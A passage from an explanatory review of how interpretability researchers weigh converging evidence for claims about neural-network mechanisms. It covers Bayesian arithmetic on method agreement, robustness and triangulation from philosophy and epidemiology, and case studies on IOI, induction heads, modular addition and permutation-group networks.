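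They then took the edges shared by all five circuits in a set (four frequency groups and a mixed control). This strict core recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found for just one group scored zero by themselves. Adding them to the core in the largest model raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own group and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 0.97 (0.733 / 0.756). Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the five models, so these edges helped with copying in general, like c, d, e and f in the first version of the example.

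Patching supported the same conclusion. In every model above 70 million parameters, swapping residual-stream activations between frequency groups made the model give the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. However, the model settled on its answer in later layers when the words were rare.

To check whether these tests would have detected a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other was to recall it from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of the models. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The transfer efficiency was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

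Comparing circuits by their components instead of their edges can hide these differences. Many studies list only the components in a circuit and, when testing it, keep every outgoing edge from each one. Under this test, the strict core's accuracy in the largest Pythia model rose from 0.12 to about 0.97, because the extra edges made up for what the core lacked. Two circuits can therefore contain the same components and pass this test even if the selected edges are inadequate.

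The results for subject-verb agreement show where the two 2026 papers differ.

| | Wu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What changed | Sentence template | Word frequency |
| One circuit for each | Prompt | Dataset |
| Overlap across the change | Almost zero between two groups of templates | 0.54 to 0.84 |
| Transfer | Failed in one direction for one published pair | Efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99 |

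The measurements are compatible, since changing the template is a bigger change than using rarer words. But Wu and colleagues take low overlap as evidence that the model runs redundant algorithms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this conclusion requires transfer tests. The second position is stronger, because circuits with low overlap transferred well in the copying task. Still, the failed transfer shows that some templates may need different circuits. Testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how common this is.

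### The indirect-object circuit by three methods

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand in 2022, by intervening on components and tracing their effects back from the output. In their account, the model completes "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave the milk to" in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads such as L3H0 and induction heads such as L5H5 detect that "John" has already appeared.
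2. S-inhibition heads such as L8H6 use this information to steer later heads away from "John", the subject.
3. Name-mover heads such as L9H9 attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Automated scoring supports parts of this account, although denoising ranks most of the heads that detect the repeated name much lower than noising does. Exact edges are less stable than the heads' roles. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which different IOI templates produced different circuits, and a name-mover head kept its role while carrying different internal signals. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who followed the IOI circuit through the training of Pythia models and found that the algorithm stayed the same while individual components entered and left the circuit.

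Parameter decomposition provides a different kind of check, because it breaks up the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each weight matrix into simple pieces. Each piece c has a vector v that determines what it reads from an input x, a vector u that determines what it writes, and a switch g that is 0 or 1 for each token. The matrix's output is approximately

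y ≈ Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

For example, if v = (1, 0), u = (0, 2) and x = (3, 5), the piece reads the number 3 and writes (0, 6) when its switch is on.

There are many ways to split a matrix like this, so Cao and colleagues narrow the choice by also training the switches to act as features that reconstruct the model's activations, as in a sparse autoencoder. Because the switches depend on recorded activations, the method isn't a purely weight-based check. The researchers applied it to all 72 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, with 6,144 pieces per matrix, and gave it no information about the IOI circuit during training.

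They then looked for connections between pieces, scoring a pair highly if both pieces are active on the same data and the first writes in a direction that the second reads. Pieces from L3H0 and L5H5 were among the strongest inputs to L8H6, and pieces from L8H6 fed into the name-mover heads. These connections match the order of steps in the manual account, and the decomposition adds detail. In L5H5, for example, one query piece responds to names and one key piece responds to tokens that follow names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

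For L8H6, they deleted a query piece and a key piece directly from the model's weights. The head's attention to the repeated name fell substantially, which is causal evidence that it depends on those pieces. Unlike the learned switches, the deletion applies to every token, so it could also affect other behaviour. The main analysis measured the effect on attention, not on the model's choice of name, so a further test would be whether the edited model answers "John" more often.

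Cao and colleagues separately tested the precision of such edits on one GPT-2 MLP matrix by deleting pieces chosen for their effect on a particular feature. The effects were 3.1 times as concentrated on that feature as those of random deletions, but only 4% of the total change in feature activations was in the intended feature. The decomposition may also depend on how the model's weights are written. Training minimises errors in each head's query and key coordinates. Rewriting the weights in an equivalent form can stretch those coordinates, so it might lead to different pieces.

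Patching and parameter decomposition both support the claim that heads that detect the repeated name send information to L8H6, which influences the name-mover heads. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the decomposition was applied to heads whose roles patching had already established. Only the decomposition and its edit support the claim about which pieces of L8H6's weights control its attention. No method has produced a list of edges that stays the same across templates and search methods.

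### Four kinds of evidence for induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated patterns using information from a head in an earlier layer. In a text like "A B … A", this previous-token head records at B's position that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, the induction head uses that record to attend to B and copies B to the output.

The simplest evidence comes from attention patterns. Researchers give a model repeated random sequences and check which heads attend from the second occurrence of a token A back to B, the token that followed the first A. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that such heads were especially common in the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core contained all 25 of these heads. Attention patterns show which token a head attends to, but not how it locates that token or what it does with the information.

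The weights help explain how the head finds B. Let the earlier head have value and output matrices W_V and W_O, and the later head have query and key matrices W_Q and W_K. One measure of how strongly the earlier head can affect the later head's keys is

‖ W_V W_O · W_K W_Qᵀ ‖ / ( ‖ W_V W_O ‖ · ‖ W_K W_Qᵀ ‖ )

The formula contains only products that stay the same when the basis inside either head changes. In the Pythia models, heads with the induction attention pattern had stronger connections of this kind to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This is evidence that the induction-pattern heads can carry out the two-step mechanism, and it agrees with the attention patterns, which suggest that they do use it.

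In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training. At the same time, models suddenly become much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve later predictions. Changing the architecture so that small models could form induction heads more easily also changed when this improvement occurred. This makes a coincidence less likely, but another ability that develops at the same time could still contribute to the improvement.

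Ablation is a more direct test. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For larger models with MLPs, their evidence was mainly correlational. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed whole copying circuits from Pythia models, which reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. But the circuits also contained many edges outside the induction heads, so these ablations don't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from removing the heads.

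Attention patterns and weights therefore both support the two-step account of how induction heads find the token to copy. The circuit ablations show that copying depends on a larger set of connections that includes these heads. There is causal evidence in small models that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, but in the larger models Olsson and colleagues studied, the evidence is mainly that induction heads and in-context learning develop at the same time.

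## When does agreement between methods count as extra evidence?

Attention patterns and weights both suggest that induction heads find the token to copy in two steps. Researchers usually trust such agreement because it would be a strange coincidence if the claim were false. A strong connection in the weights may do nothing when the model runs, and an attention pattern may have some other cause, but neither problem makes the other more likely. The argument fails if a single mistake could have produced both results.

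### The arithmetic

Suppose a method passes 90% of true mechanism claims and 18% of false ones, and one in five of the claims researchers test is true. The prior odds that a claim is true are then 1:4. A true claim is five times as likely to pass as a false one, so the likelihood ratio is 5 (0.9/0.18). A pass multiplies the odds by this ratio, giving 5:4, and raises the probability that the claim is true from 20% to about 56%.

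If a second method has the same rates and its errors are independent of the first method's, a claim that passes it too has its odds multiplied by 5 again, to 25:4, a probability of about 86%.

Now suppose the errors overlap. Each method still passes 18% of false claims, but 12% of false claims pass both, instead of the 3.24% expected if the errors were independent. As before, 81% of true claims pass both. The likelihood ratio for two passes is 0.81/0.12 = 6.75, and the probability that the claim is true reaches only 63%.

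| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability that it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass | 0.9 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Two passes, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.0324 | 86% |
| Two passes, shared errors | 0.81 | 0.12 | 63% |
| A pass, then a fail, independent errors | 0.09 | 0.1476 | 13% |
| A pass, then a fail, shared errors | 0.09 | 0.06 | 27% |

A single flaw could cause this much overlap. For example, it might make both methods pass 11.5% of false claims, while each method independently passes about 7.3% of the remaining false claims. A pass from a third method with the same flaw would slightly lower the probability that the claim is true, to 61%. This is because if the claim is false, the first two passes almost certainly came from the flaw, so the third method has a 96% chance of passing it too, compared with 90% if the claim is true. A pass from a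 third method with independent errors would raise the probability to 89%.

Selective reporting can also make agreement look stronger than it is. If researchers test a false claim with five independent methods, it has a 22% chance of passing at least two. A reader who learns only that the claim passed at least two should put the probability that it is true at about 53%, which is lower than if it had passed a single method chosen in advance.

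The rates in these examples are made up. To estimate them for a real method, researchers need to test it on networks whose mechanisms they already know.

### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers call a result robust if several independent methods agree on it. Their standard example is Jean Perrin's work on Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance. Several very different methods gave similar values, which would have been very unlikely if molecules did not exist.

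Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, compared two kinds of argument to show why independent support is valuable. If an argument has m steps that must all be right, and each is independently wrong with probability p, the argument succeeds with probability (1 − p)^m. If m independent arguments support the same conclusion, and each is wrong with probability p, they all fail with probability p^m. With p = 0.1 and m = 3, the three-step argument fails 27% of the time, while the three separate arguments all fail only 0.1% of the time.

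Wimsatt also warned that robustness can be an illusion. His example was a set of twelve mathematical models of group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help whole groups. Almost all the models predicted that group selection would rarely matter, but in experiments on flour beetles it had a strong effect. The models had different authors, some sympathetic to group selection, and most of their simplifying assumptions differed. But every model made at least three of the same five false assumptions, each of which counted against group selection.

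Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, describe a similar mistake in biology. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers using both electron and light microscopes reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Most scientists now think it was an artefact and that the evidence for it depended on a shared technique for preparing the samples.

A conclusion can be true even when the methods supporting it share a weakness. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of test to argue that DNA was the substance that could pass traits from one strain of bacteria to another. Critics replied that all six tests used samples purified in the same way, and that these samples might have contained up to 5% undetected protein. The conclusion was right, but the six results were weaker evidence for it than they appeared.

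Not every shared assumption is a problem. Stegenga and Menon point out that two microscopes can both depend on wave optics without weakening the argument from their agreement, because wave optics is so well established. Interpretability methods can likewise all assume that components add their outputs to the residual stream, because transformers are built that way.

### Can varied evidence make a claim less likely?

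Stegenga and Menon show that agreement between methods is sure to add evidence if their results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, because the likelihood ratios then multiply. Results from methods that use different instruments and theories can fail this condition, so their agreement may not add evidence. In Stegenga and Menon's example, half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla, and the murderer has blond hair and type A blood. Each trait occurs in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

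Stegenga and Menon accept that this example is contrived. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found the same problem in a more realistic model, where a source of evidence is either reliable or systematically biased towards one answer. In one of their examples, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 50% and two testable consequences. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. The source has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it has a 33% chance of always giving a positive answer.

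One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. A second positive report from the same source, about the other consequence, lowers it to 67%. Because each consequence is fairly unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, two positive reports suggest that the source always gives positive reports. The probability of that bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If the second report came from a separate, equally reliable source, the hypothesis would have a calculated probability of 93%.

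Researchers face a similar risk when they use one learned alignment map to test two predictions of a proposed algorithm. If both tests succeed, the network may implement the algorithm, or the map may be flexible enough to make almost any algorithm pass. Testing the second prediction with a different method would help distinguish these possibilities.

In Claveau and Grenier's model, two sources with fully independent reliability always give stronger support than two with fully shared reliability, but a partial increase in independence sometimes weakens the support. They conclude that the benefit of variety is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". *Variety of Evidence* (2020) is more favourable to variety. It measures variety by entropy and finds that more varied evidence gives stronger support in many but not all of its models.

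### Triangulation in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have turned the argument into practical rules. They often have to infer causes without running an experiment, and each way of doing so has known biases. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining results from approaches whose main biases are different and largely unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers should allow for differences in when and how long people were exposed to the suspected cause. They should also state each approach's main biases and, where possible, the direction in which each bias would push the result. Ideally, some biases would push in opposite directions.

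By this definition, applying several statistical methods to one dataset is not triangulation, because the same measurement errors and unmeasured causes can affect all of them. *Triangulation in biomedical research* gives the example of an incorrectly recorded outcome, which could bias several methods in the same direction.

Even studies with very different designs can share a bias. Lawlor and colleagues compare a randomised trial of statins with a study of people with variants of the gene that statins target. Both can estimate how much LDL cholesterol affects heart disease. But if statins also affect the heart in some other way, the gene variants probably do too, and both studies would attribute that effect to cholesterol.

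Researchers testing mechanism claims can often tell which way a method tends to err. Zero ablation can exaggerate a component's importance, while ablation with the least harmful constant tends to understate it. If a component still has a large effect under the second method, that effect is less likely to come from damage caused by the inserted value.

### Which interpretability methods share assumptions?

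The main methods rest on different assumptions, and not all of them provide evidence of capacity or use on their own.

| Method | Main assumption | What it bears on | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading weights | The signals needed to activate a connection can occur | Capacity | The connection is interference, or its size depends on how the weights are written |
| Probes | The probe finds information that the network could use | Whether information is present | Later layers ignore the information |
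| Feature dictionaries | Activations are combinations of a few meaningful features | Which units to describe | Another dictionary gives different features, or the features reflect only the structure of the text |
| Patching and ablation | The new value does not disrupt the network or open a dormant pathway | Use on the tested inputs | The patch creates an effect, or backups hide one |
| Changes during training | Nothing else relevant changes at the same time | Use, indirectly | Another ability develops alongside the proposed mechanism |

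Methods overlap most obviously when they are versions of the same intervention. *Verdict Tier 4*, part of an online scheme for grading mechanism claims, treats mean ablation and resample ablation as closer to replication than to triangulation, because both assume the same causal model of the intervention. If both find a large effect, the result doesn't depend on which of the two replacement values was used, but both may still have disrupted the network. Gradient-based scores such as edge attribution patching also overlap with patching, since they approximate its result.

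Other overlaps are harder to see. Suppose researchers find a large virtual weight between two transcoder features, then change the earlier feature in the replacement model and see the later one respond. Both results depend on the same transcoder, even though one comes from weights and the other from an intervention. If the transcoder skips a step that the original network performs, both results will support the wrong mechanism. Changing the corresponding activations in the original network would be a better check.

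Probes and feature dictionaries can share a weakness too, because both look for patterns in recorded activations, and neither shows whether the network uses those patterns. If a probe and a dictionary both detect sentiment in layer 12, their agreement strengthens the evidence that the layer contains information about sentiment, but adds little evidence that this information affects the output.

Reading a head's weights and ablating its whole output have less in common, because interference in the weights doesn't make an ablation more likely to disrupt later layers. Still, researchers using either method assume that the head is the right unit to study. Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists could still decode information about a task after excluding the neurons that individually responded to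 it. Similarly, a mechanism spread over several heads could be hard to find by studying one head at a time.

Methods can also share a weakness because they use the same inputs. In the earlier example where every input is 0 or 1, probes, ablations and patches could all seem to show that a component multiplies when it really takes the minimum. Using more methods on the same inputs would not reveal the mistake.

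### Combining evidence of capacity and use

When weights show that a head could perform a computation and an ablation shows that the output depends on the head, the two results support different parts of a claim, and both parts must be true for the claim to hold. If we are 90% sure that the head can perform the computation, and 80% sure that the model uses the computation if the head can perform it, we should be 72% sure of the whole claim.

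Results from different methods support the whole claim only if they concern the same component and the same computation. In the gated network described earlier, the weights show that route A could compute x1·x2, and ablation shows that the output depends on route B. Both results are correct, and both routes compute x1·x2, but the two results together don't show that the network uses route A.

A difference in the computation is easier to miss. Suppose a head's weights would turn "France" into "Paris", and ablating the head makes the model worse at naming capitals. The drop might still come from something else the head does, such as helping the model recognise the format of the question. When researchers ablated heads whose weights had linked them to comparative adjectives, accuracy on unrelated control tasks also fell.

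A better intervention would test a prediction derived from the weights. Researchers could run the model on a prompt about France and change only the head's input, replacing France's activation with Italy's. If the weights have the proposed role, the head should now promote "Rome" instead of "Paris", and the model's answer should shift toward "Rome". This would link the computation inferred from the weights to the model's output, at least on the prompts tested. The swap could still mislead by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so researchers should also check that blocking the head's normal output weakens the original answer.

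### Agreement across languages

*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) uses "triangulation" to mean agreement between tests in several languages, rather than between methods. The aim is to reject circuits that respond to a sentence's surface features, such as its language or script, instead of its meaning.

One proposed experiment concerns translation into French. English, German and Spanish versions of a sentence have the same meaning, including any information about a person's gender. Changing "he" to "she" counts as a change of meaning. The score M measures how strongly the model prefers a gender-inclusive French form to the likelier of the masculine and feminine forms. Long's rule combines four tests:

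- **Necessity:** ablating the circuit must lower M by at least a set amount.
- **Sufficiency:** patching in the circuit's activations from a sentence with a different meaning must move M in the predicted direction by at least a set amount.
- **Stability:** patching in activations from a sentence with the same meaning in another language must barely change M.
- **Cue-only controls:** patching components that identify the language, while holding the proposed circuit fixed, must also barely change M.

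Long allows a different circuit for each language, with a learned map to convert activations between them, and limits how far a converted activation may lie from the one it replaces. The final score is the share of interventions that give the predicted result. Researchers accept the mechanism only if this share is above a threshold overall and in every language.

Long proposes setting the threshold by running the same tests on placebo circuits, which are either random or chosen to predict surface features. The share of placebos that pass estimates the false-pass rate, like the 18% in the earlier example. This estimate may be too low if plausible but wrong circuits pass more often than the placebos.

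The combined score can also hide consistent failure on one kind of test. If the four kinds are equally common, a circuit that always fails one can still score 75%. A threshold for each kind of test, as well as for each language, would prevent this. Long also notes that several redundant circuits may pass, and that a language model used to check whether sentences have the same meaning can share errors with the model under study if both belong to the same family.

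Long planned to run experiments on models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and on a dedicated translation model. The paper gives only expected outcomes, so it provides no evidence yet that the rule rejects bad circuits or keeps good ones.

Even if a circuit passed the tests across languages, this would not count as agreement across methods, because every test depends on ablation or patching. A patch that opens a dormant pathway in English might do the same in German and Spanish. Weight reading and ablation might also agree on English prompts even if the mechanism works only in English. Lawlor and colleagues similarly distinguish comparing many populations, which tests how well one approach has minimised its biases, from triangulation, which compares different approaches. A claim about a mechanism shared by several languages needs agreement across both languages and methods.

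### What disagreement can mean

When two methods disagree, they may be answering different questions. Lawlor and colleagues discuss research on blood pressure and heart disease in which genetic studies found the largest benefit from lower blood pressure, observational studies a smaller one, and drug trials the smallest. Given the known biases, a different order would have been expected. But the genetic studies reflected about 55 years of lower blood pressure, compared with about 13 years in the observational studies and 5 in the trials. After allowing for this, the results were broadly consistent.

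The same can happen with interventions on networks. In the capital-city study, for example, zeroing 12 neurons and swapping their values between questions measured different things, so the large effect of one and the tiny effect of the other did not conflict. Researchers can often resolve apparent conflicts like this by writing down exactly what each method measured.

Alternatively, one method's assumptions may be wrong. Many studies have found that people who were breastfed have a slightly lower body mass index (BMI), but in Britain richer mothers are more likely to breastfeed. The link with BMI disappeared in poorer countries where richer mothers were not more likely to breastfeed. A trial with about 17,000 mothers in Belarus greatly increased breastfeeding but had no effect on the children's BMI. Lawlor and colleagues also found that breastfed children were less likely to live in homes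 that pigeons had entered, and this link was as strong as the one with obesity. Breastfeeding can't plausibly keep pigeons out, so wealth or something related to it is a better explanation for both links.

Results that seem to conflict may also reveal how a system is organised. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a region of the mouse brain that helps to plan movements. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one hemisphere, its normal activity quickly returned, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not return before the planning period ended. This suggested that either side can maintain the plan and help to restore the other, much as either of two redundant routes in a network can produce the answer.

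The remaining possibility is that the claim is false. In the earlier example with independent errors, a pass followed by a fail reduces the probability that the claim is true to 13%, below the initial 20%. With shared errors, the probability falls only to 27%, because methods that make the same mistakes rarely disagree about a false claim. In both cases, researchers should be much less confident after the second result than after the first.

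Researchers can avoid this conclusion too easily by always blaming the method that disagrees. Stegenga and Menon cite a historian's argument that supporters of the mesosome treated agreement as evidence for it but attributed conflicting results to differences in the experiments. To guard against this, researchers can state in advance which results would count against the claim and separately test any explanation for a failure.

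For example, suppose a head's weights suggest that it copies names, but ablating it changes nothing. If backup heads are compensating for it, ablating them together with the head should reduce the model's accuracy more than ablating the backups alone. If the apparent copying in the weights is only interference, the head should not promote the name it attends to when the model runs. If the head does promote the name, but no combination of ablations shows that the answer depends on the head, then the head probably can copy names but isn't used to do so on these prompts.

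## How has converging evidence fared where the answer could be checked?

Researchers can find out how often interpretability methods mislead them by studying networks small enough to check thoroughly. Some of these networks contain a circuit that researchers planted during training. Others learn arithmetic, where researchers can test every input and use mathematics to narrow down the possible algorithms. They know the correct outputs in advance, but not the mechanism the network uses to produce them. Some explanations of these arithmetic networks turned out to be incomplete, even though several kinds of evidence had seemed to confirm them.

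### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113 and argued that it represents numbers as angles. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues divide the proposed algorithm into three steps. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p.

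1. The embedding represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values to get cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), adds the results for several frequencies, and picks the c with the highest total.

The second step relies on identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

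A cosine is largest when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With p = 5 and k = 1, each number is a multiple of 72 degrees, so 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288. The identity gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144 degrees, the angle for 2. The scores are then:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
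| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When p is 5, one frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second widens its lead over the closest wrong answers from 0.69 to 2.5. When p is 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong answers 0.998. The transformer used five frequencies.

### Evidence for the Fourier algorithm

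In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on four transformers and on four simpler networks without attention. In the simpler networks, a few frequencies explained at least 98% of the variation in the embedding and output weights. Terms for a, b and their sum at those frequencies explained 90% of the variation in the neurons' activations. The last step needs only the terms for the sum, and these explained 12% of that variation.

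Ablations showed that this 12% mattered. Without the terms for the sum, the loss was 5.95, which is worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73). With only those terms, the loss was 0.007, about 400 times that of the intact networks. Those terms are therefore enough to get nearly every answer right, but they don't account for all of the networks' confidence.

Training curves added a fourth kind of evidence. These networks first memorise their training examples and much later suddenly begin to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. In a related network, Chughtai and colleagues measured the loss using only the terms in the proposed algorithm. This loss began to fall before the network improved on new examples, as expected if the algorithm caused the improvement.

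These results strongly support the claim that the networks use a few frequencies and depend on terms for the sum. They are weaker evidence about how the networks get from the separate angles to the sum, and researchers found an alternative explanation for that step.

### Clocks and pizzas

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that different training settings can produce a different second step, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). Zhong's team called the original algorithm the Clock and the alternative the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

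The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, and it is closer to the centre when the points are farther apart. Later layers can double the halfway angle to recover the sum, but the distance from the centre still affects the score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) explains how ReLU neurons can produce the second formula. Each neuron adds the two inputs' cosines after shifting both by the same angle, and the sum over many neurons with different shifts approximates an integral.

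Both algorithms place numbers on circles and end with the same cosine, so finding that cosine in the logits or ablating its frequency doesn't distinguish them. The extra factor in the Pizza does distinguish them. With p = 113 and k = 1, both 28 + 28 and 0 + 56 equal 56, and the Clock gives them identical scores. In the Pizza, the factor is 1 for the first pair but 0.014 for the second. A Pizza network needs several frequencies because each one is weak for different pairs of numbers.

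Zhong and colleagues found that some networks contained both algorithms. McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a more general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that leave a given remainder form an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and only one number from 0 to 90 is in both cosets.

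Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use in this way. But each neuron responds to a set of numbers that are close together if one moves around the circle in steps whose size depends on the neuron's frequency. McCracken and colleagues call these sets approximate cosets. The correct answer is the number that the sets for all the frequencies share.

They prove that m randomly chosen frequencies will, with probability at least r, put the correct answer ahead of all others by more than δm if

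m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For p = 113, r = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, this requires six frequencies, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found. The theorem assumes that each neuron's weights follow a cosine wave. McCracken and colleagues tested this assumption in MLP networks and transformers with one to four layers.

This general account explains why networks with different designs have similar neurons. But the Clock and the Pizza still respond differently to pairs with the same sum, so understanding how a given network adds requires telling the two apart.

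Researchers can now also prove what training will produce in some cases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs. For an approximation of the usual training loss, they proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single frequency. If the neurons are spread evenly over all frequencies, the score for a possible answer c is proportional to

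2·[c = a + b] + [c = 2a] + [c = 2b]

plus a constant, where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise. In the example of 3 + 4 with p = 5, the right answer, 2, scores 2, while 1 and 3 score 1 because they equal 3 + 3 and 4 + 4. The idealised Fourier algorithm gives all the wrong answers the same score. Looking only at which answer wins would miss this difference.

### Multiplying permutations with matrices

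Modular addition is one example of a group, a set whose rule for combining any two members meets certain conditions. A harder example for a network is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five items. Here xy means rearranging the items by y and then by x, which can give a different result from yx.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for any finite group. It uses a representation, ρ, which assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for xy. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations. The proposed network looks up the matrices for the two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer z the score

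tr( ρ(x) ρ(y) ρ(z)⁻¹ )

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If z is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In one S5 network, most of the evidence concerned the "standard" representation, which writes each rearrangement of five items as a 4-by-4 matrix. The matrix's trace is the number of items left in place, minus 1, so the correct answer scores 4 and an answer that differs by one swap scores 2. The network also used the simpler "sign" representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps.

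Several results seemed to converge on this explanation:

- **Logits:** The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using only this part of the logits reduced the loss on new examples by 70%.
- **Weights:** The embeddings could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, which matched the 16 entries of the standard representation and the single entry of the sign representation.
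- **Activations:** Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrices for the product xy from the neurons almost exactly.
- **Ablations:** Removing the standard representation's terms for xy raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55.

They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups.

### A rival account without matrix multiplication

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which matched cosets. One such coset in S5 contains the 24 rearrangements that move the item in position 5 to position 1.

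A neuron can test whether xy belongs to this coset without multiplying matrices. Suppose y moves the item in position 5 to position j, and x moves the item in position i to position 1. Then xy moves the item from position 5 to position 1 only if i = j. Let v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4). The neuron receives vᵢ from x and −vⱼ from y, so its total input is

vᵢ − vⱼ

The total is zero only if i = j. If i = 2 and j = 4, for example, it is 2 − (−2) = 4. The neuron is then active, and its output weights lower the score of every answer that moves the item in position 5 to position 1. If i = 4 and j = 2, the total is −4 and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to cover that case. The network can identify the correct rearrangement by testing all 25 pairs of starting and final positions.

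The coset account also explains why the logits resembled traces. The trace in the proposed algorithm equals the number of items that z and xy put in the same place, minus 1. A network that counts these cosets shared by z and xy would count the same items. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this connection.

Across 128 networks trained on S5, the group of permutations of five items, and 100 trained on S6, the equivalent group for six, more than 99.2% of neurons were at least partly organised by cosets. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied representation matrices, except for the sign representation. The average correlation between output weights was 0.81 for neurons with the same coset and about zero for neurons with different but closely related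 subgroups, even though the latter often shared a representation.

### Causal tests that could not settle the dispute

Stander and colleagues also designed interventions to test the coset account. For example, they predicted that reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons would do no harm, but that reversing only one would stop the inputs from cancelling. The results matched their predictions. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss, which they said the matrix account did not predict.

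Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no nontrivial subgroups, so the networks can't use the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy modulo 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
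| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had a similar effect in both kinds of network. The absolute-value result can be explained simply, without cosets. ReLU(u) equals (u + |u|)/2, and in these networks the contributions from u cancel across neurons, so replacing ReLU(u) with |u| roughly doubles the useful signal.

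Networks without coset circuits pass these intervention tests about as often as the coset account predicts for networks with them, so passing was only weak evidence for the account, though failing could have refuted it. The pattern in the neurons' values and output weights was better evidence against explicit matrix multiplication.

### An account that includes both findings

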